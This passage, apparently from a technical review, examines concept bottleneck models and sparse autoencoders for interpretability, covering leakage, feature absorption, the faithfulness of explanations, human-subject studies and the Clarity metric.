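To compare models fairly, the researchers count how many concepts contribute to each class score. A concept's contribution is the size of its score times its weight, and the count is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions make up at least 95% of the total. If five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first three make up 9.5 out of 10, so the count is 3. The table gives accuracy in percent when the average count is 5, a limit that doesn't apply to the network without concepts.

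| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |
| Discover-then-Name, larger CLIP | 48.12 | 43.92 | 60.23 |
| Discover-then-Name, smaller CLIP | 38.21 | 35.38 | 46.71 |

Discover-then-Name's ImageNet accuracy with the smaller CLIP falls from the 72.9% that Rao and colleagues reported to 46.7%, so it must have depended on many units at once. The comparison with Mechanistic CBM isn't entirely fair, because Mechanistic CBM starts from a network trained on the task, while Discover-then-Name can only use CLIP.

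With five concepts per prediction, a person can follow individual errors. In one case the model wrongly diagnosed a skin cancer because it scored "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" as present, and setting that concept to 0 corrected the prediction. But when De Santis and colleagues trained the model with random words in place of the concepts, the real concepts were more accurate only when three to five contributed to a class score. With ten or more, the random words were about as accurate. They acknowledge that leakage remains even when few concepts contribute. The new concept layer is also as unreadable as the units it replaced, and they acknowledge having no systematic way to tell whether it learned a concept as intended or through a spurious correlation.

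Using few concepts per class score doesn't prevent leakage by itself. De Santis and colleagues tested an earlier design that labels each concept only on pictures of the classes it supposedly belongs to. With random words as concepts, this design matched the network without concepts while using only one or two concepts per class score. A concept that is present only in pictures of goldfinches is nearly the same as the label "goldfinch". Mechanistic CBM avoids this by choosing the pictures for each concept from across the classes.

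### Missing concepts and concepts that don't steer

Kulkarni and colleagues wanted units that people could use to interpret and control a model. They measured the interpretability of their 65,536 units by how closely each unit's values followed CLIP's score for the best-fitting phrase. To measure steerability, they gave an image-description model a blank white picture, set one unit to a high value, and compared the model's one-word description with the unit's name. A unit named "bread" made the model output "bread", but one named "white wing tips" made it output "hair".

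Only 18.8% of the units were above average in both interpretability and steerability. About 38.7% were above average in interpretability and 43.9% in steerability, so 17% would be above average in both if the two properties were unrelated. The small difference between 18.8% and 17% shows that they are only weakly related. Because the cutoffs are averages, units above both are not necessarily good.

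Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found a similarly weak link between interpretability and steering in language models. They trained 90 SAEs and scored each on how well a language model could predict its units' activity from their descriptions and how well the units steered generated text. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair, the more interpretable SAE also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation disappeared among the units with the strongest effect on the next word. A clear description therefore doesn't guarantee that a unit will steer text well.

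Kulkarni and colleagues also checked the large dictionary against two lists of concepts that other researchers had compiled for ImageNet. They found no unit for 27% of the concepts on one list and 45% on the other, even though the SAE had trained on ImageNet pictures. Their method labels each unit with only its best phrase, so a concept can appear to be missing when its unit has been labeled with a near-synonym. Still, a user who needs a particular concept can't count on an SAE having a unit for it.

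Their solution, the Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoder, keeps the best 30,000 units and deletes the rest. It then adds a unit for each concept the user wants that the remaining units lack. The added units learn to match CLIP's scores for the user's phrases and to help rebuild the activations. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
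| Original SAE, all units | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Deleted units | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Kept units | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| Added units | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Combined model | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Most of the improvement comes from deleting weak units, which raises the average without making any unit clearer. The added units fill gaps and have the highest interpretability scores, but they learned their concepts from one version of CLIP, and the scores come from a larger version. The scores therefore measure agreement with CLIP more than agreement with people. The researchers tested the model on steering but not on classification, so its accuracy can't be compared with that of the other bottlenecks.

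### Comparing units with human labels

In a small comparison on a dataset of scenes, Rao and colleagues measured the overlap between their named units and attributes labeled by humans. The units scored 18.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, while using CLIP to match pictures directly to each attribute's name scored 22.0.

Klotz and colleagues developed a fuller test. They count a unit as active in a picture when its value is above 0, and compare this with human labels. One concept may be spread over several units, such as one for stripes and one for bellies, so their method can match a concept with a small group of units. It first picks the unit that best fits the labels, then adds units that cover the remaining pictures until the fit stops improving. The group counts as active if any of its units is active.

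The measure of fit is the $F_1$ score, which is twice the number of correct detections divided by the number of detections plus the number of true cases. Suppose a concept appears only in pictures 1 to 4. A unit active on pictures 1, 2 and 3 scores 6/7, or 0.86. Adding a unit active on pictures 4 and 5 raises the score to 8/9, or 0.89, so that unit stays in the group despite its false positive on picture 5. Larger dictionaries offer more chances for such matches, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

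A good match can still be a coincidence, since a unit that responds to a species also matches its common attributes. The researchers therefore used an image generator to edit pictures so that only one attribute changed, such as a bird's breast going from solid to spotted, and checked the edits by hand. They then measured

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the units matched to the added attribute and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average change in those matched to the removed one. If the units for "spotted" switch on in 40% of the pairs and those for "solid" switch off in 30%, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. A perfect dictionary would score 2.

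The researchers tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 units on CLIP activations. In TopK SAEs for the bird pictures, the match with human labels kept improving up to 2,048 units, but the score on edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. Units in the larger dictionaries fitted the labels better but responded less to the attributes themselves. On everyday scenes, where the edits removed whole objects, three of the four designs also did worse on edited pictures once the dictionary was large enough, even though their match with the labels held up or improved. JumpReLU was the most stable design. The researchers recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

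One likely reason is how often each unit is active. In most of these SAEs, 32 units were active per picture. With 128 units in the dictionary, each is active on a quarter of the pictures on average, which is too often for most bird attributes. With 4,096 units, the average is below 1%, so a common attribute has to be divided among many units. The best size therefore depends on the data and on the concepts people care about. These results may not hold for dictionaries with 65,536 units.

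No SAE performed nearly as well as linear probes trained separately for each attribute, so the activations contain information about these concepts that the SAEs don't isolate in a few units. Some gap is unsurprising because only the probes learned from human labels. The noisy CUB annotations also limit the test.

Klotz and colleagues also tested several older measures on an untrained SAE and on random values. One, which measures whether the pictures that strongly activate a unit resemble each other, gave similar scores for the trained SAEs, the untrained SAE and the random values. Another was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The match with human labels and the TAPAScore both dropped clearly, as they should.

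### Cases that a unit misses

Chanin and colleagues studied a simpler concept, the first letter of a word, which anyone can check. In an SAE trained on a small Google language model, one unit appeared to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a unit that responded to variants of "short" was active instead.

This second unit also carried information about the first letter. Its decoder direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main unit's, but the second unit's value was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers switched it off, the language model became much less likely to name the right first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" part from the unit's direction beforehand, switching the unit off no longer had a significant effect.

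Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" activates both. An SAE with one unit for each direction needs two active units whose values add up to 2. If the "short" unit instead points along the sum of the two directions, that unit alone can reconstruct the activation with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty. The "starts with S" unit then has to stay off whenever the word is "short".

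They confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the unit for the more general feature stopped being active whenever both occurred. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't solve it. Letter units tended to miss many words in SAEs with few active units per word, and to have more false positives in SAEs with many.

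Absorption is hard to notice when judging a unit by its examples, because they don't include the cases it misses. Suppose an SAE for clinical notes had one unit for anxiety and another for panic disorder. The anxiety unit's strongest examples could all be correct even if the unit was off for every patient with panic disorder. Setting the unit to 0 would then not remove the influence of anxiety for those patients. With a feature list, a clinician could see that the code for panic disorder was missing.

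### Known and unknown concepts

If SAE units are close to the concepts a network uses, they should make it easier to detect a concept from few or poor examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 units whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this method with five standard ones that use the dense activations directly.

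They then imagined a researcher who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With the SAE available, this researcher would choose it for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result on new data would be slightly worse than without it. The SAE also didn't improve results on average when examples were scarce, one answer was rare, or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language, the SAE often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. Probes that used more units were more accurate but harder to read.

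Peng and colleagues think such results are compatible with SAEs being useful. They point out that an SAE's code is computed from the activations, so it can't contain more information about a concept than the activations do. Someone who can already name a concept has many ways to detect it, including asking a language model. An SAE has an advantage when nobody knows which concept to look for. In a study they cite, researchers asked what makes people click on news headlines, and the SAE supplied candidates such as "protests or actions of dissent". These ideas are easy to understand once proposed, but the researchers could not have listed the right ones in advance.

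This distinction explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAE units to look for spurious correlations and errors in datasets, and found that simple methods without an SAE gave similar results. A search through the units can also miss concepts because of the gaps that Kulkarni and colleagues found.

Once a person has used an SAE to discover a concept, the model doesn't have to keep using the SAE's definition of it. Mechanistic CBM already replaces each unit with a newly trained classifier. A researcher could go further and turn the concept into a feature list or a written question, which people can check in ways they can't check a unit.

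### How much of a prediction the units explain

The surrogate in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* works from concept values $p_k$ and the importance $\alpha_{ik}$ of each concept for each class $i$. It makes only the simplest calculation a reader could make from these:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,p_k.$$

Earlier tests fed the concepts through further layers of the network or through an extra trained one. One of these tests never used the concepts' importances, so it gave a perfect score even when the researchers replaced them with random numbers. The simple sum gives a much worse score when the importances are random.

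The researchers compared seven methods that discover concepts, with five concepts per class, on a network that recognizes about 100 kinds of object. The SAE was the most faithful. Its top prediction matched the network's for 99.2% of the pictures, but its probabilities differed from the network's by 0.195 on average, compared with 0.384 for the next best method. A difference of 0.2 could mean that the network assigns 90% to cat and 10% to dog, while the explanation implies 70% and 30%. A reader would then predict the network's answer correctly but misjudge its probability. The researchers conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. When the task was to estimate a person's age from a photograph, the SAE's explanation differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average.

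Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how few concepts are enough to reproduce a prediction. Their sparse autoencoder learns one dictionary shared by several image networks, plus a private dictionary for what is specific to each network. They rebuilt each image's activations from the dictionary and passed them to a linear ImageNet classifier. When they kept only the ten most important shared concepts for an image, the predicted class was the same as with the full dictionary in 62% to 88% of cases, depending on the network. When they removed only those ten, the predictions agreed in 26% to 48% of cases.

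The ten concepts clearly matter, and they are few enough for a person to look at. But the researchers ranked them by how much they supported the correct class, which a user wouldn't know. They also made the comparison with the SAE's own reconstruction, which captures about 60% of the variation in the activations, so a prediction can match the full dictionary's and still differ from the one the classifier makes from the original activations.

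## How much can people check, and does showing fewer concepts help?

A clinician could check the antipsychotic model from the patient example in four ways. She could decide whether lorazepam belongs on the list for anxiety, judge whether a particular patient has anxiety, work out what the model will predict for that patient, or notice that the prediction is wrong. Researchers have tested people on tasks like these, mostly with news stories, photographs and apartment prices rather than patients. People who do well at one task can do badly at another, so it matters which task a study measured.

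### Accepting or rejecting a feature

In Lage and Doshi-Velez's method, a person accepts or rejects one feature at a time, but a simulated user gave all the answers in their experiments. As evidence that real people can do this quickly, they cite *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006). Its eight participants, six graduate students and two employees of an IT company, received five text-sorting problems, including telling posts about baseball from posts about hockey and finding news stories about Hurricane Mitch.

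For each problem, the researchers used the full set of labelled documents to rank words and short phrases by how much information each one's presence gives about the category. They mixed the top 20 with words from much lower in the ranking and showed them one at a time to participants, who marked each as relevant or "not relevant/don't know".

On average, people found 65% of the top 20 words, and 58% of the words they marked as relevant were in the top 20. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents scored 38% and 35% on the same measures. Participants agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.68). They took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to judge a whole document. At that speed, a person could answer the 40 questions in the psychiatric experiment in about two minutes, though diagnosis codes may take longer to judge than everyday words.

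Some of the errors came from missing context. One participant rejected "ct" as a clue to stories about company earnings and realized only when reading the documents that it stood for "cents". But even imperfect answers helped train the classifier. Raghavan and colleagues multiplied the counts of the accepted words by ten, which made the classifier rely on them more. With seven labelled documents, the $F_1$ score rose from 0.04 to 0.60 for Hurricane Mitch and from 0.49 to 0.60 for baseball and hockey.

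These participants answered a different question from the one Lage and Doshi-Velez ask. They judged whether a word helps to tell two categories apart, which it can do without being part of either category's meaning. By this standard, "other insomnia" would be a good feature for anxiety if anxious patients often sleep badly. One participant with no background in finance often confused earnings stories with stories about acquisitions, yet missed only six of the 20 best words and had five false alarms. The study therefore shows that people can spot predictive words quickly, but not that they would keep a merely associated code out of a concept's definition.

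### Recognizing concepts in a picture

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how many concepts people can handle at once, using 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each participant saw ten photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms, with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present. The screen added up the weights of the marked concepts into a score for each of four kinds of scene, and the participant then guessed which of the four the model had predicted. A separate group saw no concepts, only ten example pictures for each kind of scene.

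| What people saw | Median time per photograph | Present concepts that people recognized | Correct predictions of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people spent more time on each photograph but less on each concept (about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 with 32). They also missed more of the concepts that were in the photographs.

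For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the concepts people marked gave the highest score to the scene the model had predicted. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct marks lead to the model's answer, so a person who recognized every concept correctly would reach 100%. Guessing would give 25%. Mistakes in recognizing concepts therefore lowered the result by about 35 percentage points.

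Shorter lists helped people recognize concepts but made almost no difference to how well they predicted the model. Perhaps the extra concepts in the longer lists made up for some of the ones people missed. The advantage over example pictures was also small compared with how much participants varied.

The researchers then showed people how often explanations of different lengths matched the model and asked which length they preferred. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%), 32 (21%), 4 (12%) and 64 (6%). Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit comes from people's preferences, and it is closer to the most they will tolerate than to a number they can check reliably. Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, and recognition was already worse with 16 than with 8.

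### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of whether readable models help people, with 3,800 participants in four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Each person saw a model with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and either could read its coefficients or saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which both models almost always gave the same price, and everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment. Differences in behavior therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

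The features in these experiments were plain facts, such as the number of bathrooms, so the experiments tested how people read the label predictor $f$. A person using a concept bottleneck model also has to consider whether the concept values are right.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted its output best. Those who saw the coefficients of the eight-feature model did worst, behind even the people who saw no coefficients. Short models are easier to follow, and showing people the coefficients of a long one can make its output harder to predict.

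Being able to predict the model's estimates didn't make people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people with a model estimated prices more accurately than people without one, but less accurately than the model alone, so they would have done better by following it more closely. Their estimates differed from those of the readable two-feature model about as much as from those of the hidden eight-feature model.

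To test whether people catch errors, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model adds \$350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment \$700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who were shown the model's coefficients, including the \$350,000 per bathroom, corrected this price less than people who weren't. On a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced, people made better estimates without the model. In the second experiment, with 750 people, the researchers divided the prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States and found similar results.

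In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far each person then moved towards the model's price:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the person's estimates before and after seeing the model's price $m$. Someone who first says \$1.0 million, sees \$1.4 million and settles on \$1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the readable two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. This time, people who could read the coefficients corrected the overpriced apartments as well as the others did.

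The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned half of the participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could read the coefficients again corrected the price less when they had no warning. The warning led people to correct it more, whether or not they could read the coefficients, and the readable model no longer did significant harm.

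A short, readable model can therefore make errors harder to catch for people who work through cases one at a time. The participants were laypeople using one simple model, and clinicians might behave differently. The researchers, by contrast, read the coefficients, saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and used that to design the unusual apartments. A readable rule, such as a feature list, can help in the same way when someone has time to look for faults before anyone uses the model.

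### Sparse weights and per-example gates

None of these studies asked how a model should choose which concepts to use. One method is to penalize the weights of the label predictor:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum_i L_Y\big(W c^{(i)} + b,\ y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1.$$

The penalty sets many weights to 0, so each class's score depends on only a few concepts. But these concepts differ between classes. Suppose a bird model has 112 concepts and each of the 200 species has nonzero weights on five of them. A reader needs only five concepts to understand the goldfinch's score. To see why the goldfinch scored higher than the other 199 species, she also needs their scores, which together may depend on all 112 concepts.

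In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) count a concept as active for a picture if its value is not 0 and at least one class has a nonzero weight on it. By this count, a label-free CBM with sparse weights had an average of 4,238 active concepts for each ImageNet picture, or 94% of those available. A concept that barely affects an unlikely class counts as much as one that decides the prediction. De Santis and colleagues count only the concepts that make up 95% of a class's score, and get much smaller numbers for the same kind of model.

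The alternative is to set most concept values to 0 for each picture, so different pictures can use different concepts. Schrodi and colleagues find concepts by splitting a trained network's activations into parts, much as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does. For each picture, they subtract a learned offset from every concept score and keep only the largest results, as in a TopK SAE. On ImageNet, the model used 42 of its 3,000 concepts per picture and was 79.3% accurate, compared with 79.8% when it used all of them and 80.9% for the original network.

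They also asked ten people trained in machine learning to compare this model's explanations with those of a label-free CBM, collecting 200 ratings. The participants found the new model more comprehensible in about 65–70% of cases and the label-free CBM in about 15%. This doesn't show that using fewer concepts helps, because participants saw only the top five concepts from each model.

A more likely reason is that the new model's concepts were easier to find in the pictures. The researchers inspected seven correctly classified examples and judged that 31 of the new model's 35 top concepts were visible, compared with 12 of 35 for the label-free CBM. For each picture in the user study, the two models were either both right or both wrong, and people's preferences were similar whether the models were right or wrong. The study therefore measured which explanation people preferred and couldn't show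 whether an explanation helps anyone notice a wrong prediction.

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, select concepts with learned gates. A gate $z_m$ is open (1) or closed (0) for each concept $m$, depending on a threshold $\tau$:

$$z_m = \mathbb{1}\big[\sigma(v_m \cdot E_{\text{img}}(x)) > \tau\big], \qquad \text{score}_y = \sum_m W_{ym}\, z_m\, c_m.$$

Here $E_{\text{img}}(x)$ is CLIP's vector for the picture, $v_m$ is the gate's vector of learned weights, and $c_m$ is the concept value. Suppose three concepts have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and gate scores of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the second concept's gate closes. If the weights for a species are 2, 3 and 1, its score is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.2.

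During training, a penalty keeps most gates closed, and the researchers tried three versions of it. The $\ell_1$ version penalizes the sum of the gate scores, and the $\ell_0$ version penalizes an estimate of how many gates are open. The Bernoulli version treats each gate as a random switch that should open only once in 10,000 cases unless opening it helps the prediction. The researchers then fixed the gates and refitted the label weights $W$ at each threshold.

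A person can see which gates are open but not why, because each gate's rule is dense: a weighted sum of 512 or 768 unnamed numbers. Training uses only the species labels and the penalty, so a gate learns to open when its concept is useful, whether or not the concept is in the picture. The selection of open gates can therefore itself carry information about the species.

The bird experiments suggest that this happens. When Panousis and Marcos used CLIP's similarity scores as concept values and kept the 32 highest for each photograph, the model was 43.2% accurate. With Bernoulli gates on the same kind of scores, it used only about 14 attributes and was 76.4% accurate. Most of this gain must come from which attributes the gates select, but annotators had marked only 18% of the selected attributes as present in the photograph.

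### The Clarity metric

Panousis and Marcos propose a metric, also called Clarity, that penalizes a model for reaching high accuracy through wrong concepts. It combines three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- Sparsity ($S$) is the share of concepts that are inactive for a picture.
- Precision ($P$) is the share of active concepts that annotators marked as present. It counts as 0 if no concept is active.
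- Accuracy ($A$) is the share of pictures for which the model predicts the right class.

Clarity is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{A}} = \frac{3SPA}{PA + SA + SP}.$$

The bird model with the highest Clarity has Bernoulli gates and gets its concept values from a predictor trained on the annotators' labels. Its accuracy is 0.775, its sparsity 0.966 and its precision 0.538:

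$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.966} + \frac{1}{0.538} + \frac{1}{0.775}} = \frac{3}{1.035 + 1.859 + 1.290} \approx 0.72.$$

Clarity is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lowest of its three numbers. The most accurate model in the comparison, which uses CLIP scores and $\ell_0$ gates, classified 83.2% of the birds correctly, but its active concepts were right only 15.3% of the time. Its Clarity is 0.33, while an ordinary average of the three numbers would be 0.61. The table compares this model with the one above and with another that uses CLIP scores. The numbers of active attributes, out of 312, are calculated from the sparsity.

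| Model | Species accuracy | Active attributes per photograph | Active attributes that are right | Binary accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained concept predictor, Bernoulli gates | 77.5% | about 11 | 53.8% | 90.2% | 0.72 |
| CLIP scores, $\ell_0$ gates | 83.2% | about 51 | 15.3% | 78.5% | 0.33 |
| CLIP scores, $\ell_1$ gates | 68.8% | about 8 | 17.5% | 88.2% | 0.37 |

Of the 51 attributes that the most accurate model activates, only about 8 are right. In the researchers' example photographs, annotators marked 28 to 34 of the 312 attributes as present, so attributes picked at random would be right about 10% of the time.

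Binary accuracy is the usual concept accuracy, applied here to the gates. It also counts the attributes that the model and the annotator both consider absent, so when most attributes are absent, a model can score well mainly by leaving them out. If a photograph shows 30 attributes, a model that activates nothing still agrees with the annotator on the other 282, which gives it a binary accuracy of 90.4%, slightly better than the best model in the table. The model in the last row scores 88.2% even though more than four in five of its active attributes are wrong, because it activates so few that it gets nearly all the absent ones right.

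### What fewer concepts cost

Panousis and Marcos took an ordinary CBM without gates, kept only the concepts whose probability exceeded a threshold, and refitted the label predictor for each threshold. The last row repeats the model with the highest Clarity.

| Threshold on the concept's probability | Active attributes per photograph | Active attributes that are right | Species accuracy | Clarity |
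|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 162 | 18.9% | 81.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | about 75 | 35.2% | 79.3% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | about 20 | 65.3% | 61.7% | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | about 10 | 76.7% | 46.9% | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | about 3 | 87.8% | 15.4% | 0.26 |
| Learned gates instead | about 11 | 53.8% | 77.5% | 0.72 |

As the threshold rises, the remaining concepts are more often right, but they hold less of the information needed to identify the species. The learned gates avoid most of this loss in accuracy by giving up precision. With about ten attributes per model, roughly three quarters of the ordinary CBM's attributes are correct, compared with about half of the gated model's, but the gated model identifies far more birds. The gated model scores higher on Clarity, though a person who wants to compare the displayed attributes with the photograph might reasonably prefer the ordinary CBM.

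Clarity also depends very little on how many concepts a person has to read. If the best model used 31 attributes instead of 11 and nothing else changed, its sparsity would fall only from 0.966 to 0.90, and its Clarity from 0.72 to 0.70. Panousis and Marcos found that leaving sparsity out of the Clarity formula didn't change how the models ranked. Sparsity measures the share of a large pool of concepts that is inactive. A reader's effort depends instead on how many concepts are shown. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people took more than twice as long per picture with 32 concepts as with 8.

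Panousis and Marcos also tested models with sparse weights, using the bird attributes as concepts. A label-free CBM was 70.1% accurate, and 16.9% of its active concepts were correct. A post-hoc CBM, which adds a concept layer to an already trained network, was 55.5% accurate, and 10.9% of its active concepts were correct. They suggest that sparse weights suit a class on average but often explain individual pictures badly. However, their own Bernoulli gates reached only 18% precision with CLIP scores, compared with 54% with the trained concept predictor. The source of the concept values seems to matter much more than whether the weights or the gates are sparse. Panousis and Marcos also caution that the older methods were designed for much larger concept lists.

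Calculating precision requires human labels for each picture, and any errors in those labels count against the model. The results also depend on the data. On a set of scene photographs with 102 attributes, the best model had a Clarity of 0.51, and only 34.5% of its active attributes were right.

### Trust is not error detection

To see whether Clarity matches people's judgments, Panousis and Marcos recruited 50 participants online and gave each of them 30 cases, drawn from 100 bird photographs and eight models. In each case, participants saw the model's active concepts and how much each one counted for or against its prediction. They then judged whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). The researchers call a model's average score its trust.

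| Measure | Correlation with trust across the models |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean of the three ingredients | 0.97 |
| Precision | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic mean of the three ingredients | 0.91 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 |

The correlations for sparsity and accuracy are not statistically significant. The others are strong, but eight models are too few to show that Clarity correlates with trust more strongly than precision alone does. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.97 runs from about 0.86 to above 0.99.

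The models also fall into two groups. Those with a trained concept predictor averaged 0.79 for trust and 0.56 for Clarity. Those with CLIP scores averaged −0.03 for trust, close to "I can't tell", and 0.25 for Clarity. Any measure that separates these two groups will correlate strongly with trust.

The study's trust score also doesn't measure how well participants detect errors, because it averages their answers over correct and incorrect predictions. A participant who answered "almost sure it's right" every time would give a model the highest possible trust score and catch none of its mistakes. Participants judged whether each prediction was correct, so one could measure error detection by comparing their answers for the two kinds of prediction.

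People's stated trust in a model may not predict how they use it. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the readable two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely.

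## Which concept definitions keep out spurious correlations?

Suppose a hospital x-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of each picture. A pneumonia model trained on these pictures can come to depend on the machine, and it will then make errors at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. In a concept-based model, this can happen in three ways:

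- Through the concept definition. The network learns to score "cloudy lung" partly from the mark, so the concept itself is wrong for some patients.
- Through the link from concept to label. The model correctly detects the concept "lying down", and the label predictor gives it a large weight because only very ill patients lie down for their x-ray at this hospital.
- Through leakage. The score for "cloudy lung" is on the correct side of 0.5 for every patient, but it is 0.97 with the mark and 0.91 without it, and the label predictor uses the difference.

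How much of this a reader can see depends on the kind of concept.

| Kind of concept | In the concept definition | In the link to the label | Leaked beside the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list with a 0/1 value | Visible as an item on the list | Visible as a weight | Nothing gets through except the listed items |
| Hard neural concept | Hidden | Visible as a weight | Mostly blocked if the label predictor trained on true concept values |
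| Soft score or concept embedding | Hidden | Weights mix the concept with leaked information | Hidden |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) unit | Suggested by the unit's examples | Visible as a weight if a linear classifier uses the unit | Hidden |

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) points out that even accurate concept labels can't show which spurious correlations the bottleneck layer learned from its training data.

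### A listed drug can stand for a hospital

A reader can see an item on a list without recognizing it as a problem. Suppose Lage and Doshi-Velez's algorithm proposes hydroxyzine for the anxiety list. A clinician would probably accept it, because doctors prescribe hydroxyzine for anxiety. But suppose the data come from two hospitals with 1,000 depressed patients each (an invented number). Hospital A treats more severe cases, and its doctors prefer hydroxyzine to lorazepam, which can be addictive.

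| | Patients with hydroxyzine | Share who get an antipsychotic | Patients without it | Share who get an antipsychotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 200 | 40% | 800 | 40% |
| Hospital B | 20 | 10% | 980 | 10% |
| Both together | 220 | 37% | 1,780 | 23% |

Within each hospital, hydroxyzine makes no difference to a patient's chance of getting an antipsychotic. In the combined data, it seems to raise that chance from 23% to 37%, because most patients who take it are at hospital A. An algorithm that selects codes that improve predictions would therefore favor it, and the weight on "anxiety" would partly reflect whether a patient was treated at hospital A.

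The clinician can't tell this from the drug's name. She would have to know how the two hospitals prescribe, or ask for each hospital's figures separately. She would also need to know that hydroxyzine treats itching, and so might mostly indicate allergies at a third hospital. The list does show her which drug to ask about, whereas with a neural network that uses all 989 codes, she wouldn't know where to start.

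Once she finds the problem, it might be better to keep hydroxyzine on the list and give hospital A its own concept and weight than to reject the drug. Some anxious patients there take only hydroxyzine, and the concept would miss them without the drug on the list.

### Birds on new backgrounds

In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested whether concepts protect a neural network from spurious correlations with the background. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto pictures of places. In training, each species had its own kind of place, so black-billed cuckoos, for example, always appeared on a forest path. The researchers then shuffled the places for testing, and the cuckoos appeared in a coffee shop. The table compares the error rates on these test images with those on the original photographs.

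| Model | Species errors, original photographs | Species errors, shuffled backgrounds | Concept errors, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 17.5% | 62.7% | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 7.2% |

The concept models made fewer errors on the shuffled backgrounds, but they still misidentified about half of the birds. Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to several species sharing each concept. If ten species have red bills, the training images show red bills against ten kinds of background, so no single background goes with the concept.

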